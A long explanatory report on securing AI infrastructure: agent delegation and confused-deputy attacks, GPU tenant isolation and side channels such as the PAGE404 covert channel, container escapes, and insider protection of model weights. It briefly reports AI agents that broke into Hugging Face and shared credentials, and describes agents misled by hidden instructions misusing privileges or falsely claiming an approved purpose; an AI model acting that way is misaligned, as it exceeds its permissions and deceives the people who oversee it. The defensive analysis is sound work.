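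If the assistant had been running under an administrator's account, the attempt could have succeeded. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. A persuasive user or a document with hidden instructions can get a trusted program to use its rights for the wrong party. A role check doesn't catch the misuse because it checks only that the program has the permission, not whom the program is acting for.

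The log can also be misleading, since it shows an administrator's account making an ordinary change. Six national cyber security agencies warned of this in May 2026 guidance. In their example, the system "produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*).

Many companies put a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy attaches the password or key to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees it and can't leak it. But Thakker points out that if the proxy attaches the key to every request, the proxy becomes a confused deputy, because an attacker who controls the agent can use the key without stealing it.

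His remedy is to give every agent its own identity and, when it works for a person, to send that person's identity with each request. The agent may then do only what both are allowed to do:

*allowed(request) = allowed(agent) ∩ allowed(user).*

Suppose an engineer can change the settings of all 40 tenants, and an agent can propose changes for any tenant but can't apply them. The agent can propose changes for all 40 when it works for this engineer, but for only one when it works for a colleague who looks after a single tenant. If the agent used the engineer's login instead, it could apply changes to every tenant, and nobody reading the log could tell its actions from the engineer's.

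Intersecting an agent's permissions with a user's doesn't help when the agent acts alone, for instance on a schedule or in response to an alarm. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* treats this as a separate pattern. No user's permissions limit the agent, so its own have to be narrow. Thakker would let an agent that sorts support tickets read the queue and change only routing and labels.

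### Delegating a single action

Even the intersection can be too wide, because an employee who asks for one thing doesn't mean to lend the agent everything the two have in common. Vuppala shows how to narrow it further with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her viewing access to a customer's dashboard:

1. The workflow takes Emily's identity from her signed-in session and finds the exact dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what she may discover.
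2. A policy check confirms that she works on that customer's account and may request viewing access. The assistant shows her what it will submit, and she confirms.
3. The workflow records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. This authority expires if the agent doesn't use it.
4. The request system compares the submission with the record and accepts it once. A request for a different dashboard would need a new confirmation.
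5. Emily adds that the owner is out and asks the assistant just to give her access. The assistant tries, but the application recognises the caller as the assistant and refuses.
6. When the proper approver agrees, a separate provisioning service makes the change. It reads the details from the workflow record, not from the assistant's messages, and first checks that Emily still works on the account.

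Request-by-request access can be built on two extensions of OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs limited access. With OAuth Token Exchange, the agent trades Emily's token for a new one that records both identities, so the application can tell the agent's calls from hers. With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent can ask for one action on one resource, such as viewing one dashboard, instead of broad access to all dashboards. Emily's employer still has to decide what she may delegate, and the application has to enforce that decision.

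Delegation gets harder when agents call other agents. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the authorisation company Permit.io, describes a chain in which agent A calls agent B, which calls service C. The service often receives only B's credential, without the limits the original user set. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens that would carry those limits down the chain, so that each agent can pass on less authority than it received.

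Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had found working credentials and shared access information with one another. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. It wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a token it legitimately holds.

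### NIST's work on agent identity

In a concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. It covered agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources. They named six candidate standards or families of standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities. One of the six, Next Generation Access Control, is attribute-based, and none is specifically role-based. They judged Next Generation Access Control suitable for agents because it supports delegation and can update policies in response to events.

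Most of Booth and colleagues' authorisation section consists of questions. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and whether policies could change when the agent gains new tools. They also pointed out that an agent may combine several sources, each of which the user is allowed to read, into an answer more sensitive than any of them. Checks on single files can miss this problem.

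In its August post, NIST drew on the comments it had received and criticised current practice. People were sharing their own passwords with agents, and developers were giving agents permanent keys with broad access. NIST also described broad role-based permissions as a continuing problem, but blamed them partly on old technology and poor implementation, which is close to what supporters of roles say. It warned that switching to newer protocols doesn't by itself narrow access.

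*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try. No single tenet is enough to stop a confused deputy, which requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions together.

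NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to test example systems and publish a practice guide, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The standards bodies are also still at work. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent Internet Engineering Task Force meeting, and that much of the discussion covered old problems.

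### The dispute over intent

Some security companies want access to depend on an agent's purpose as well. In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Itamar Apelblat argues that an agent may start by investigating an outage, follow new information into other services, and keep the permissions it received for the original job. Apelblat would give each agent a profile of approved objectives and limits. A permission would apply only when the agent's identity, declared intent and circumstances all matched the profile, and the system would restrict access if the agent's behaviour departed from that intent. Auditors could then review the profiles instead of thousands of technical permissions.

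Apelblat is the chief executive of Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, and he offers no measurements to support the argument. In his main example, he imagines two agents that use the same cloud services, one to observe and the other to make changes. Access control doesn't need to consider intent in this case, because ordinary read and write permissions already separate the two agents.

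A company may want to let an agent read customer records to answer a complaint but not to collect training data, even though the read itself is the same. The access decision then depends on the agent's purpose, which is hard to verify. If the system relies on the agent's own statement, an agent following hidden instructions can claim the approved purpose.

"Intent" also has no settled meaning. NHIMG, an industry site on machine identities, defines it as a machine-readable request that specifies a target resource, an operation, a scope and a purpose, and notes that definitions vary between vendors. Rich Authorization Requests can already express the first three, and a gateway can check them against the call the agent makes. The purpose is the only new element, and the gateway can't check it.

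A company can get better evidence of purpose from outside the agent, such as a ticket opened by a person or Emily's confirmation. But then the purpose is one more attribute, like the open task in the rule above, and the company doesn't need a new kind of permission. The rest of the proposal is monitoring for unusual behaviour, which may be worth having but takes time to set up. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent before tuning the detection rules, and the agent is already running during that time.

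### What it costs

Attribute-based rules are harder to audit than roles, because an auditor can no longer tell what an account may do by adding up its bindings. Under the rule for the 40 tenants, who can read a dataset depends on which tasks are open at that moment. A policy with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, and a log shows only those that have occurred.

Companies can limit this problem by combining roles with attributes. AWS recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a tag that marks the holder as an agent. If the role sets the upper limit on an agent's access and the attributes only narrow it, the auditor can at least read that limit.

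Another proposal is to let a language model make the decisions and explain them. Zisad trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on invented requests to a system for submitting and reviewing homework. It decided 98.5% correctly, compared with 58.5% for an attribute-based system and 14.5% for a role-based one. However, the correct answers came from a program that applied the written policies, so ordinary rules could already decide every case. The rival systems probably scored lower because they lacked some of those rules. On a yes-or-no question, 14.5% is also far worse than guessing. A 1.5% error rate is also high for a system that guards customer data.

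The decisions also depend on accurate attributes. If someone labels one tenant's dataset with another tenant's name, the rule gives the wrong company access and shuts out the right one, even though it works as written. Anyone who can edit the labels can in effect grant access, so labels need as much protection as role assignments. Attributes also go out of date. Kantara, an industry group, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains new capabilities while its authorisation level stays the same.

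Some requests will need a person's judgement, and people get tired of giving it. NIST warns that users learn to click "allow" without reading if an agent asks too often. At an October 2026 conference covered by MeriTalk, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop, but a security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies have the staff to involve someone at every step. He too opposed giving agents his own privileges or roles.

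Every check also takes time. If each decision takes 10 milliseconds, an agent that makes 200 tool calls loses two seconds, which hardly matters. A training job that opens a million small files one after another loses 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. The company could make one decision for the whole dataset, but the training job would then hold a standing permission much like a role. It could also reuse recent decisions, but some might be out of date. If the decision point fails, the gateways must either refuse every request or let requests through unchecked. Request-by-request decisions suit agents better than bulk training, because agents' needs vary and they make relatively few calls.

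## The case for giving tenants separate hardware

Tenants on the same machine share an operating system kernel, a GPU driver, a network connection and often the GPU itself, and no access-control role governs how they use these. Supporters of separate hardware therefore want operators to decide what tenants may physically share before setting permissions.

People who argue for separate hardware mostly have hard multi-tenancy in mind. Few people deny that sharing hardware carries some risk in that case, but opinions differ on how large the risk is and whether it justifies leaving expensive GPUs idle.

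### Degrees of separation

Operators can choose from at least seven arrangements. In this table, a node is one machine in a cluster, and a network fabric is the cables and switches that connect machines or GPUs.

| What each tenant gets | What it blocks | What tenants still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A namespace | Requests to read or change another tenant's objects | API server, cluster-wide settings, machines | Careful configuration |
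| A virtual cluster | Conflicts over cluster-wide settings | Machines, kernels, GPUs | A control system to run for each tenant |
| Its own node | Access to other tenants' containers after an escape | Management software, network | Idle capacity on each node |
| A virtual machine | Attacks through a shared kernel | The physical machine and its GPU | Some speed and compatibility |
| A whole GPU | Leaks through the GPU's caches and memory | Links between GPUs, the host machine | Idle GPU capacity |
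| A separate network fabric | Interception and congestion on shared links | Management software | More equipment, and smaller pools of machines |
| Its own cluster | Attacks through a shared API server | Possibly the physical machines | Many clusters to maintain |

Namespaces use almost no computing power, but operators can easily get them wrong. Kubernetes rules that block network traffic have no effect if the cluster's network plugin doesn't support them, so an operator may rely on a barrier that doesn't exist. By default, programs can also look up services in every namespace. Some objects, such as storage classes, don't belong to any namespace.

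In a virtual cluster, each tenant has its own API server and database, and can change cluster-wide settings without affecting other tenants. But the tenants' programs still run on the same machines, so an attacker who exploits the kernel can cross from one virtual cluster to another.

Giving each tenant its own node limits how far an attacker can get. A virtual machine makes the attack harder because it has its own kernel. The Kubernetes developers consider reserved nodes easier to set up and bill for than virtual machines, with fewer speed and compatibility problems. But they expect reserved nodes to lower the risk of disclosure only slightly, because the nodes still share management software.

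Even giving each tenant a whole GPU may not isolate them if their GPUs are connected. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent data covertly between programs on separate GPUs at about 70,600 bits per second, using congestion on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. They ran their attacks on a local server and on an eight-GPU machine in Google's cloud. Their attacks on a victim program took place inside one virtual machine, so they don't show that one Google customer can spy on another. The findings are more relevant to a company that rents such a machine and divides its GPUs among its own customers.

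A tenant can have its own cluster and still share a physical server with other tenants, because the cluster's nodes may be virtual machines. An operator who promises a tenant a dedicated cluster should also say which hardware is dedicated.

### What idle GPUs cost

Tenants who can't share GPUs leave much of the capacity unused. Xing, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM*, report that data centres may use as little as 10% of a GPU's capacity for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). They also note that the rate of requests can triple within minutes, so operators have to buy enough GPUs for the peak.

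Suppose a company serves 20 tenants, each with its own small model. A model uses 10% of a GPU on average and 30% at its busiest, and memory isn't a constraint. The average work adds up to two GPUs, so

*average share idle = 1 − 2 / (number of GPUs).*

| How tenants may share | GPUs needed | Average share idle |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 90% |
| In fixed partitions of one or more sevenths of a GPU | 10 | 80% |
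| In any proportion, moment by moment | 6 | 67% |

A fixed partition has to cover the tenant's peak. Two sevenths of a GPU is 28.6%, which is slightly too little, so each tenant needs three sevenths. Two partitions of that size fit on a GPU and leave one seventh that no tenant can use. With flexible sharing, six GPUs are enough even if all 20 tenants peak together. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the 14 extra GPUs needed for complete separation cost about $368,000 a year.

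The loss is this large because the models are small. A model that fully uses eight GPUs leaves no spare capacity for another tenant, and neither do most large training runs, so the loss from separating those tenants is much smaller.

Separate hardware costs more when many customers use the same model. Suppose 40 customers use a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each. The weights take up 140 GB, so each copy needs two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. If requests are few, one copy might serve everyone on two GPUs, but 40 separate copies need at least 80. Customers would also lose any prompt cache they share, and a thief could look for the weights in 40 places instead of one.

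### Time-slicing, MPS and MIG

NVIDIA's GPUs offer three main ways to share.

With time-slicing, programs take turns using the whole GPU. Each program has its own context, the GPU's record of that program's memory and running work, so a crash should end only the program that caused it. Programs also have separate address spaces and can't directly read each other's memory, although time-slicing alone doesn't limit how much memory each one takes. Xing and colleagues report that a switch takes about 100 microseconds. If each turn lasts two milliseconds, the GPU loses about 5% of its time to switching. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, builds on time-slicing by giving each tenant a virtual machine and a fixed share of the GPU's memory.

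The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at once on different parts of the GPU, which leaves less of it idle. To do this, it puts all the programs into one context. In *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn that a serious fault in one program can destroy the shared context and end everyone's work. If a model is spread over several GPUs, the failure can stop all of those GPUs.

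Liu and colleagues changed NVIDIA's open-source driver module to contain memory faults, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't. These made up 94% of the faults in a study of more than 2.1 million hours of GPU use. The changed module redirects the faulty access to a dummy page and stops only the program responsible. NVIDIA's closed software handles most of the other kinds of fault that don't disable the whole GPU, so for those Liu and colleagues prepared standby programs, which restored normal speed in 355 milliseconds in one test. NVIDIA has since added fault isolation to MPS, starting with driver version r610, for tenants with fixed shares of the processor cores. These changes keep one tenant's crash from stopping another's work, but they aren't designed to stop spying.

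Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into partitions, each with its own processor cores, memory channels and part of the main cache. A fault in one partition doesn't spread to the others. A GPU can have at most seven partitions, in a few fixed sizes, and the operator has to clear running work before repartitioning.

| Method | Isolation of memory | Effect of a serious fault | Main drawback |
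|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces, but shared caches and memory channels | Should end only the program at fault | Time lost to switching |
| MPS | One context for all programs | Can end every program, unless newer safeguards are in use | Weak isolation |
| MIG | Reserved memory channels and cache | Stays inside the partition | Seven partitions at most, in fixed sizes |

Xing and colleagues suggest combining the methods. An operator could use MIG to separate tenants who need strong isolation, and each tenant could then time-slice its partition among its own programs. This seems sensible because a tenant has little reason to spy on its own programs, but it depends on how well MIG keeps the tenants apart.

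### PAGE404

Researchers have repeatedly found parts of the machine that MIG leaves shared. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, a module that connects an ordinary processor (CPU) to a GPU that can read the CPU's memory directly. If the GPU reads part of that memory often enough, the driver moves that part into the GPU's own memory, where the GPU can reach it faster. The hardware tracks these reads with 256 counters, which all MIG partitions share.

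A program in one partition can use the counters to send a bit to a spy in another:

1. The spy reads a page of its own memory almost 256 times. At 256 reads, the driver would move the page.
2. The spy pauses. To send a 1, the other program reads enough of its own pages to take over the spy's counter, which erases the count. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The spy finishes its 256 reads and checks whether the page has become faster to read. If it has, the driver has moved the page and the bit is 0. Otherwise the bit is 1.

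This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reached 15,500 bits per second by using two groups of counters at once, but the error rate rose to about 5%.

They found another leak in the driver, which all tenants on the machine share when they run in containers. The driver processes tasks in stages, and some activity by another tenant, such as starting a program or freeing memory, can delay this work, so the spy's page takes longer to move. A channel based on these delays carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

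Both are covert channels, so they require a cooperating program on the victim's side. An attacker would need to have planted that program already, for example in a software library that the victim installs. At 8,500 bits per second, the program could send a 256-bit encryption key in 0.03 seconds but would need more than four years to send the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example. The channel therefore threatens keys and passwords rather than the weights themselves, though a stolen key may open the storage where the weights are kept.

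The delays also revealed information without the victim's help. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded the delays while 20 small language models ran in the other partition, and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. It was right up to 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they trained a classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. They also identified programs that ran only on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy, so a tenant who never uses the GPU can still leak information.

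Finally, they estimated how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model had processed, counting both the prompt and the answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested 20 prompts on a model with one billion parameters that handled one request at a time. The prompts were 8 to 18 tokens long and the answers up to 128, so the estimate mostly reflects the length of the answer.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it didn't consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack doesn't need a shared link, which is probably right, since both leaks arise in the counters and the driver. They added that tenants on systems with several GH200s could still affect one another through the driver.

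NVIDIA has a better case when it calls the leak coarse-grained, because the attack didn't recover any words from a prompt. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect that a future attack could let a spy estimate how often a victim reads a region of memory, to within 5%. The spy would need to hold a page in the same region.

The problem also affects only tenants who share a GH200. NVIDIA's vGPU software doesn't support the module's type of CPU, so the strongest separation these tenants can get is a MIG partition and a container, with a shared driver. A cloud company can avoid the problem by renting the whole module to one customer. To fix it for shared modules, NVIDIA would have to divide the counters among the partitions and keep one tenant's driver activity from delaying another's.

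### Other leaks across partitions

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak between partitions on two widely used data centre GPUs, the H100 and the H200. When a program starts a computation, it triggers a memory barrier, a signal that keeps memory operations in order. The barrier slightly slows certain reads in the other partitions, and a spy can time those reads. A language model starts thousands of computations for each answer, in a pattern that depends on the model.

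Gu and colleagues used these patterns to identify, with about 94% accuracy, which of 20 models was running. For one model, they also determined the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens with 97.4% accuracy. This worked because the model handled one request at a time. If a serving engine processes several requests together, a spy may see a set of answer lengths but can't reliably match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that small MIG partitions usually handle one request at a time, which is plausible for a personal assistant but less so for a busy service.

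The attack on models didn't work on the older A30 and A100 GPUs, where starting a computation doesn't trigger a barrier. NVIDIA said its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the signal, but gave Gu and colleagues no details of any fix for the H100 and H200.

Earlier attacks used other shared parts. Gu and colleagues report that in 2023 researchers found that MIG didn't divide a cache for address translations on the A100's generation of GPUs. NVIDIA says it has dealt with this leak on the H100's generation. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues built channels between partitions using parts of the GPU outside its processor cores, including its memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention MIGraine, a newer attack that works even when each partition is a separate virtual GPU.

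Other attacks can change data as well as reveal it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory so intensively that bits flip in nearby cells. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite two such attacks from 2026 that altered a GPU's page tables, which control what memory a program can reach, to gain wider privileges. They also cite one that worked on GPUs with error-correcting memory. They list these attacks separately from those on MIG, so the attacks are weaker evidence about partitions than about sharing a GPU in general.

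### Escapes from GPU containers

A flaw in container software can expose far more than a side channel can. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets programs in containers use a GPU, and many cloud AI services depend on it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious container take full control of the host machine. NVIDIA covered the flaw in a July 2025 advisory. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists versions before 1.17.8 as affected, so operators can remove the flaw by updating to that version.

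The toolkit had other flaws before and after this one. The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2025) reports that NVIDIA had to release version 1.17.4 because attackers could get around its fix for an earlier flaw, which had also scored 9.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2026) records another flaw, reported on July 1, 2026 and rated high, that affected versions up to 1.19.0 and was fixed in 1.19.1.

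An attacker who controls the host can read other tenants' prompts, files and model weights on that machine. Roles can't prevent this, and MIG wouldn't contain it either, since containers in different partitions still share the host's kernel. If each tenant had its own virtual machine, an attacker who escaped a container would control only that virtual machine and would need another flaw to reach the host. A reserved node would have no other tenants' containers on it.

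Each of these flaws has a fix, but operators have to install it, and they can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported. Separate hardware limits the damage until they can. This is a stronger argument for separating tenants than the one based on side channels.

### From the laboratory to a commercial cloud

GPU side channels matter to cloud customers only if strangers share GPUs. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, list Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as companies that rent out shares of a GPU. Azure offered one series of these shared-GPU machines in five regions in 2022 and in 48 by 2025.

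Jin and colleagues configured their own server like one of Azure's, giving each virtual machine a third of a GPU. From one virtual machine, they identified which of 100 websites a user in another was visiting, with 91% accuracy. They used the address-translation cache, which vGPU leaves shared between virtual machines. NVIDIA decided this was not a bug, but said its newer GPUs would isolate the cache better.

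This is closer to commercial practice than the attacks on MIG, because it copies a product that customers can rent. However, Jin and colleagues tested it on victims who were browsing the web or playing a video game, and didn't try to spy on an AI model.

An attacker also has to get a place on the victim's GPU. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 GPUs with three tenants each and assigns places at random. An attacker who rents 10 places has about a 0.7% chance of sharing a GPU with a particular victim. If the attacker returns the places and tries again, the chance reaches about 49% after 100 rounds. An attacker who could identify models would recognise the victim's and know when to stop searching. An attacker willing to spy on any tenant doesn't need to search, because every GPU is shared.

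Other tenants' activity makes the signals harder to read, though perhaps not by much. When Gu and colleagues added two busy programs to the GPU, their covert channel still worked, but its capacity fell from 1.57 to as little as 0.77 kilobits per second. Jin and colleagues expect less noise on cloud GPUs than on cloud CPUs, because fewer tenants share each one.

This research shows that MIG's isolation is incomplete, although Nazaraliyev and colleagues say NVIDIA advertises it as complete. It can't show how often such attacks happen or would succeed, because none of the researchers spied on a real customer. Customers who rent a partition should assume that a determined neighbour could learn which model they run and roughly how long its answers are. This may hardly matter to a company that serves a well-known open model. It would matter more to a law firm or an intelligence agency if the times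 and lengths of its requests revealed what it was working on.

The evidence therefore supports different arrangements for different tenants. Teams in one organisation can reasonably share GPUs through MIG or time-slicing. Each outside customer should have at least its own virtual machine, because container escapes are serious and keep recurring. A whole GPU is worth its cost for customers with sensitive work, and large models need whole GPUs anyway.

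Supporters of role-based access control can fairly reply that separate machines don't reduce excess privilege. If an attacker steals the credentials of a service account that can read every tenant's records, the storage system will accept them from any machine the network lets through. Dedicated hardware also doesn't keep out its administrators.

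## The case for guarding model weights from insiders and cloud operators

Even with narrow roles and separate hardware, some researchers, administrators and cloud technicians can reach the weights. Those who worry most about theft want no such person to be able to take a copy alone, even with proper authorisation. They would apply the same rule to the company that owns the data centre.

Guarding against insiders and cloud operators is more justified for model weights than for most data, because a thief who copies the weights has the finished product and can run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer can't get the copy back, even by closing the thief's account within minutes.

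### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out the main framework in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, a US research organisation. They listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Their main recommendations included keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems and authorising fewer people to read them.

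They also defined five security levels, each intended to stop an attacker of matching strength. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person with some expertise, for days | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, for weeks | $10,000 |
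| 3 | A crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, for months | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency's standard operation | 100 people, for a year | $10 million |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, for years | $1 billion |

RAND's level 3 covers both a syndicate and an insider, but the resources it lists are the syndicate's. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has much less money but starts with access. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same, although some of the measures differ. RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim that a system stops most level 5 operations.

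### Two people for one file

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted several measures of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers without a government behind them. One is two-party authorization, which requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. A system of this type might work as follows:

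1. An engineer asks to read one checkpoint and gives a reason and a length of time.
2. The system checks that the engineer's role allows such requests and that the request comes from an approved device.
3. A colleague reviews the request. The engineer can't approve it, whatever roles the engineer holds.
4. The system issues a credential that works for that checkpoint only and soon expires.
5. The log records both names.

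This is Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule. It works best alongside RAND's advice to authorise fewer people. Suppose each of *n* authorised people has a probability *p* of turning thief, or of losing control of their account, in a given year. If these events are independent, then

*P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

*P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.*

With *p* at 1%, the results are:

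| Authorised people | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Requiring a second approval means a thief must compromise two people instead of one. Cutting the list from 50 people to 10 and adding this requirement reduces the yearly risk from about 40% to 0.4%. However, the 1% is invented, and the calculation generously assumes that people are compromised independently, when one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues at once. A busy approver may also approve a thief's request without reading it, in which case the second approval adds no protection.

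Two-party authorization also covers only access that a person requests. The serving engine reads the weights each time it starts, possibly on thousands of machines, and nobody can approve every read by hand. Someone who can change the engine's code could make it copy the weights elsewhere, so code changes need a second approval too. Anthropic lists stricter change management among its controls. However, an administrator who can read the machine's memory can copy the weights from there without changing the code.

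### Approved software and slow exits

Anthropic also limits which programs can run on employees' devices. With a binary allowlist, a device runs only the programs on an approved list. This stops most malware, however it arrived. It does little against an employee who misuses an approved program, since ordinary tools for copying files are probably on the list. It also doesn't catch a malicious update to a program the company already trusts.

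Several other measures mainly stop outsiders who have stolen a password or token, because an employee using a company laptop in the office passes them all. The weight security appendix of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes four: hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks.

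Limits on outgoing traffic apply to insiders and outsiders alike. They take advantage of the size of the weights, which Anthropic describes as "multi-terabyte". The time needed to send them out is

*time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second.*

For a model of two terabytes, this gives:

| Route out | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A fast connection | 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
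| 100 machines, each limited to 10 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| One limit for the whole system | 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| The same limit, with the weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days |

A security team has a good chance of noticing and stopping a theft that takes 18 days, but little chance of stopping one that takes 27 minutes. The limit has to cover the whole system, because otherwise a thief can send part of the weights through each machine. A thief can also compress the weights to shorten the transfer, and may accept a slightly worse model as a result.

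Serving customers takes much less bandwidth than stealing the model. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 310,000 tokens per second, excluding transmission overhead. Research clusters are harder to limit because people move datasets and checkpoints in and out of them. A company that keeps copies of its weights in several regions also needs a fast route between them, which a thief may try to use. A traffic limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

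In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and said it hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very hard to finish stealing model weights before being detected. To set the limits, the company had to work out how data leaves its systems, which it says had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

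The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer ties them to a fixed list. The company promises to maintain or improve them, but the details may change. For future systems that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's level 4 and protect against malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive, but says it can't commit to this alone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories to guard against insiders.

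Outsiders can't easily check how well the controls work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic's latest risk report lists ten controls on the weights and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. The redactions may be sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but they leave readers unable to tell which controls are strict and which are partial.

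### From weights to know-how

Traffic limits work because weights are large, but the know-how behind a model can be small enough to pass on in a conversation, and someone with enough computing power can use it to improve every model they train. RAND's July 2026 report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, extends the 2024 framework to these "algorithmic insights" and adds six attack vectors to the original 38. The new ones include former employees, people who draw out secrets in casual talk, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder.

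RAND's central principle is compartmentalization, or dividing the know-how so that few people hold all of it. At level 2, RAND recommends role-based access control and informal need-to-know sharing. Level 3 adds attribute-based control, just-in-time access and formal compartments with their own membership lists. At level 4, two people or a team must be present for access to the most sensitive insights, and encryption separates the compartments. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. RAND therefore treats roles and request-by-request decisions as earlier steps towards protection from insiders.

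Suppose 100 researchers all know a complete training recipe. If the company divides it among four compartments of 25 people each and lets only three managers see the whole, the number of people who could give away the full recipe falls from 100 to three. But the 100 researchers form 4,950 pairs who could once discuss any detail, and only 1,200 of those pairs now share a compartment, so about three quarters of the possible conversations are now restricted.

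Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to impose noticeable constraints at level 3 and to reshape how a company works at levels 4 and 5. Their level 5 measures include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on the insights. They concede that the ban on joining two compartments is particularly hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas.

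The framework rests on the judgement of 20 experts, who took part in a workshop in May 2025 or sent in their views separately. They rated how feasible each attack would be rather than counting real thefts. They divided largely by profession on physical protections such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most people from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The experts who stressed the cost of strong security and those who stressed the need for it generally didn't deny each other's point, which leaves each company to decide how much its secrets are worth.

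RAND allows a company to protect some assets more than others, for example by aiming for security level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its know-how. This seems a reasonable compromise, because guarding a set of files disrupts research less than guarding conversations.

### Insiders who aren't on the payroll

Contractors can also have inside access to a company's systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the route the same day. The contractors could prompt the models but didn't get the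 weights, which shows the value of separating the two kinds of access.

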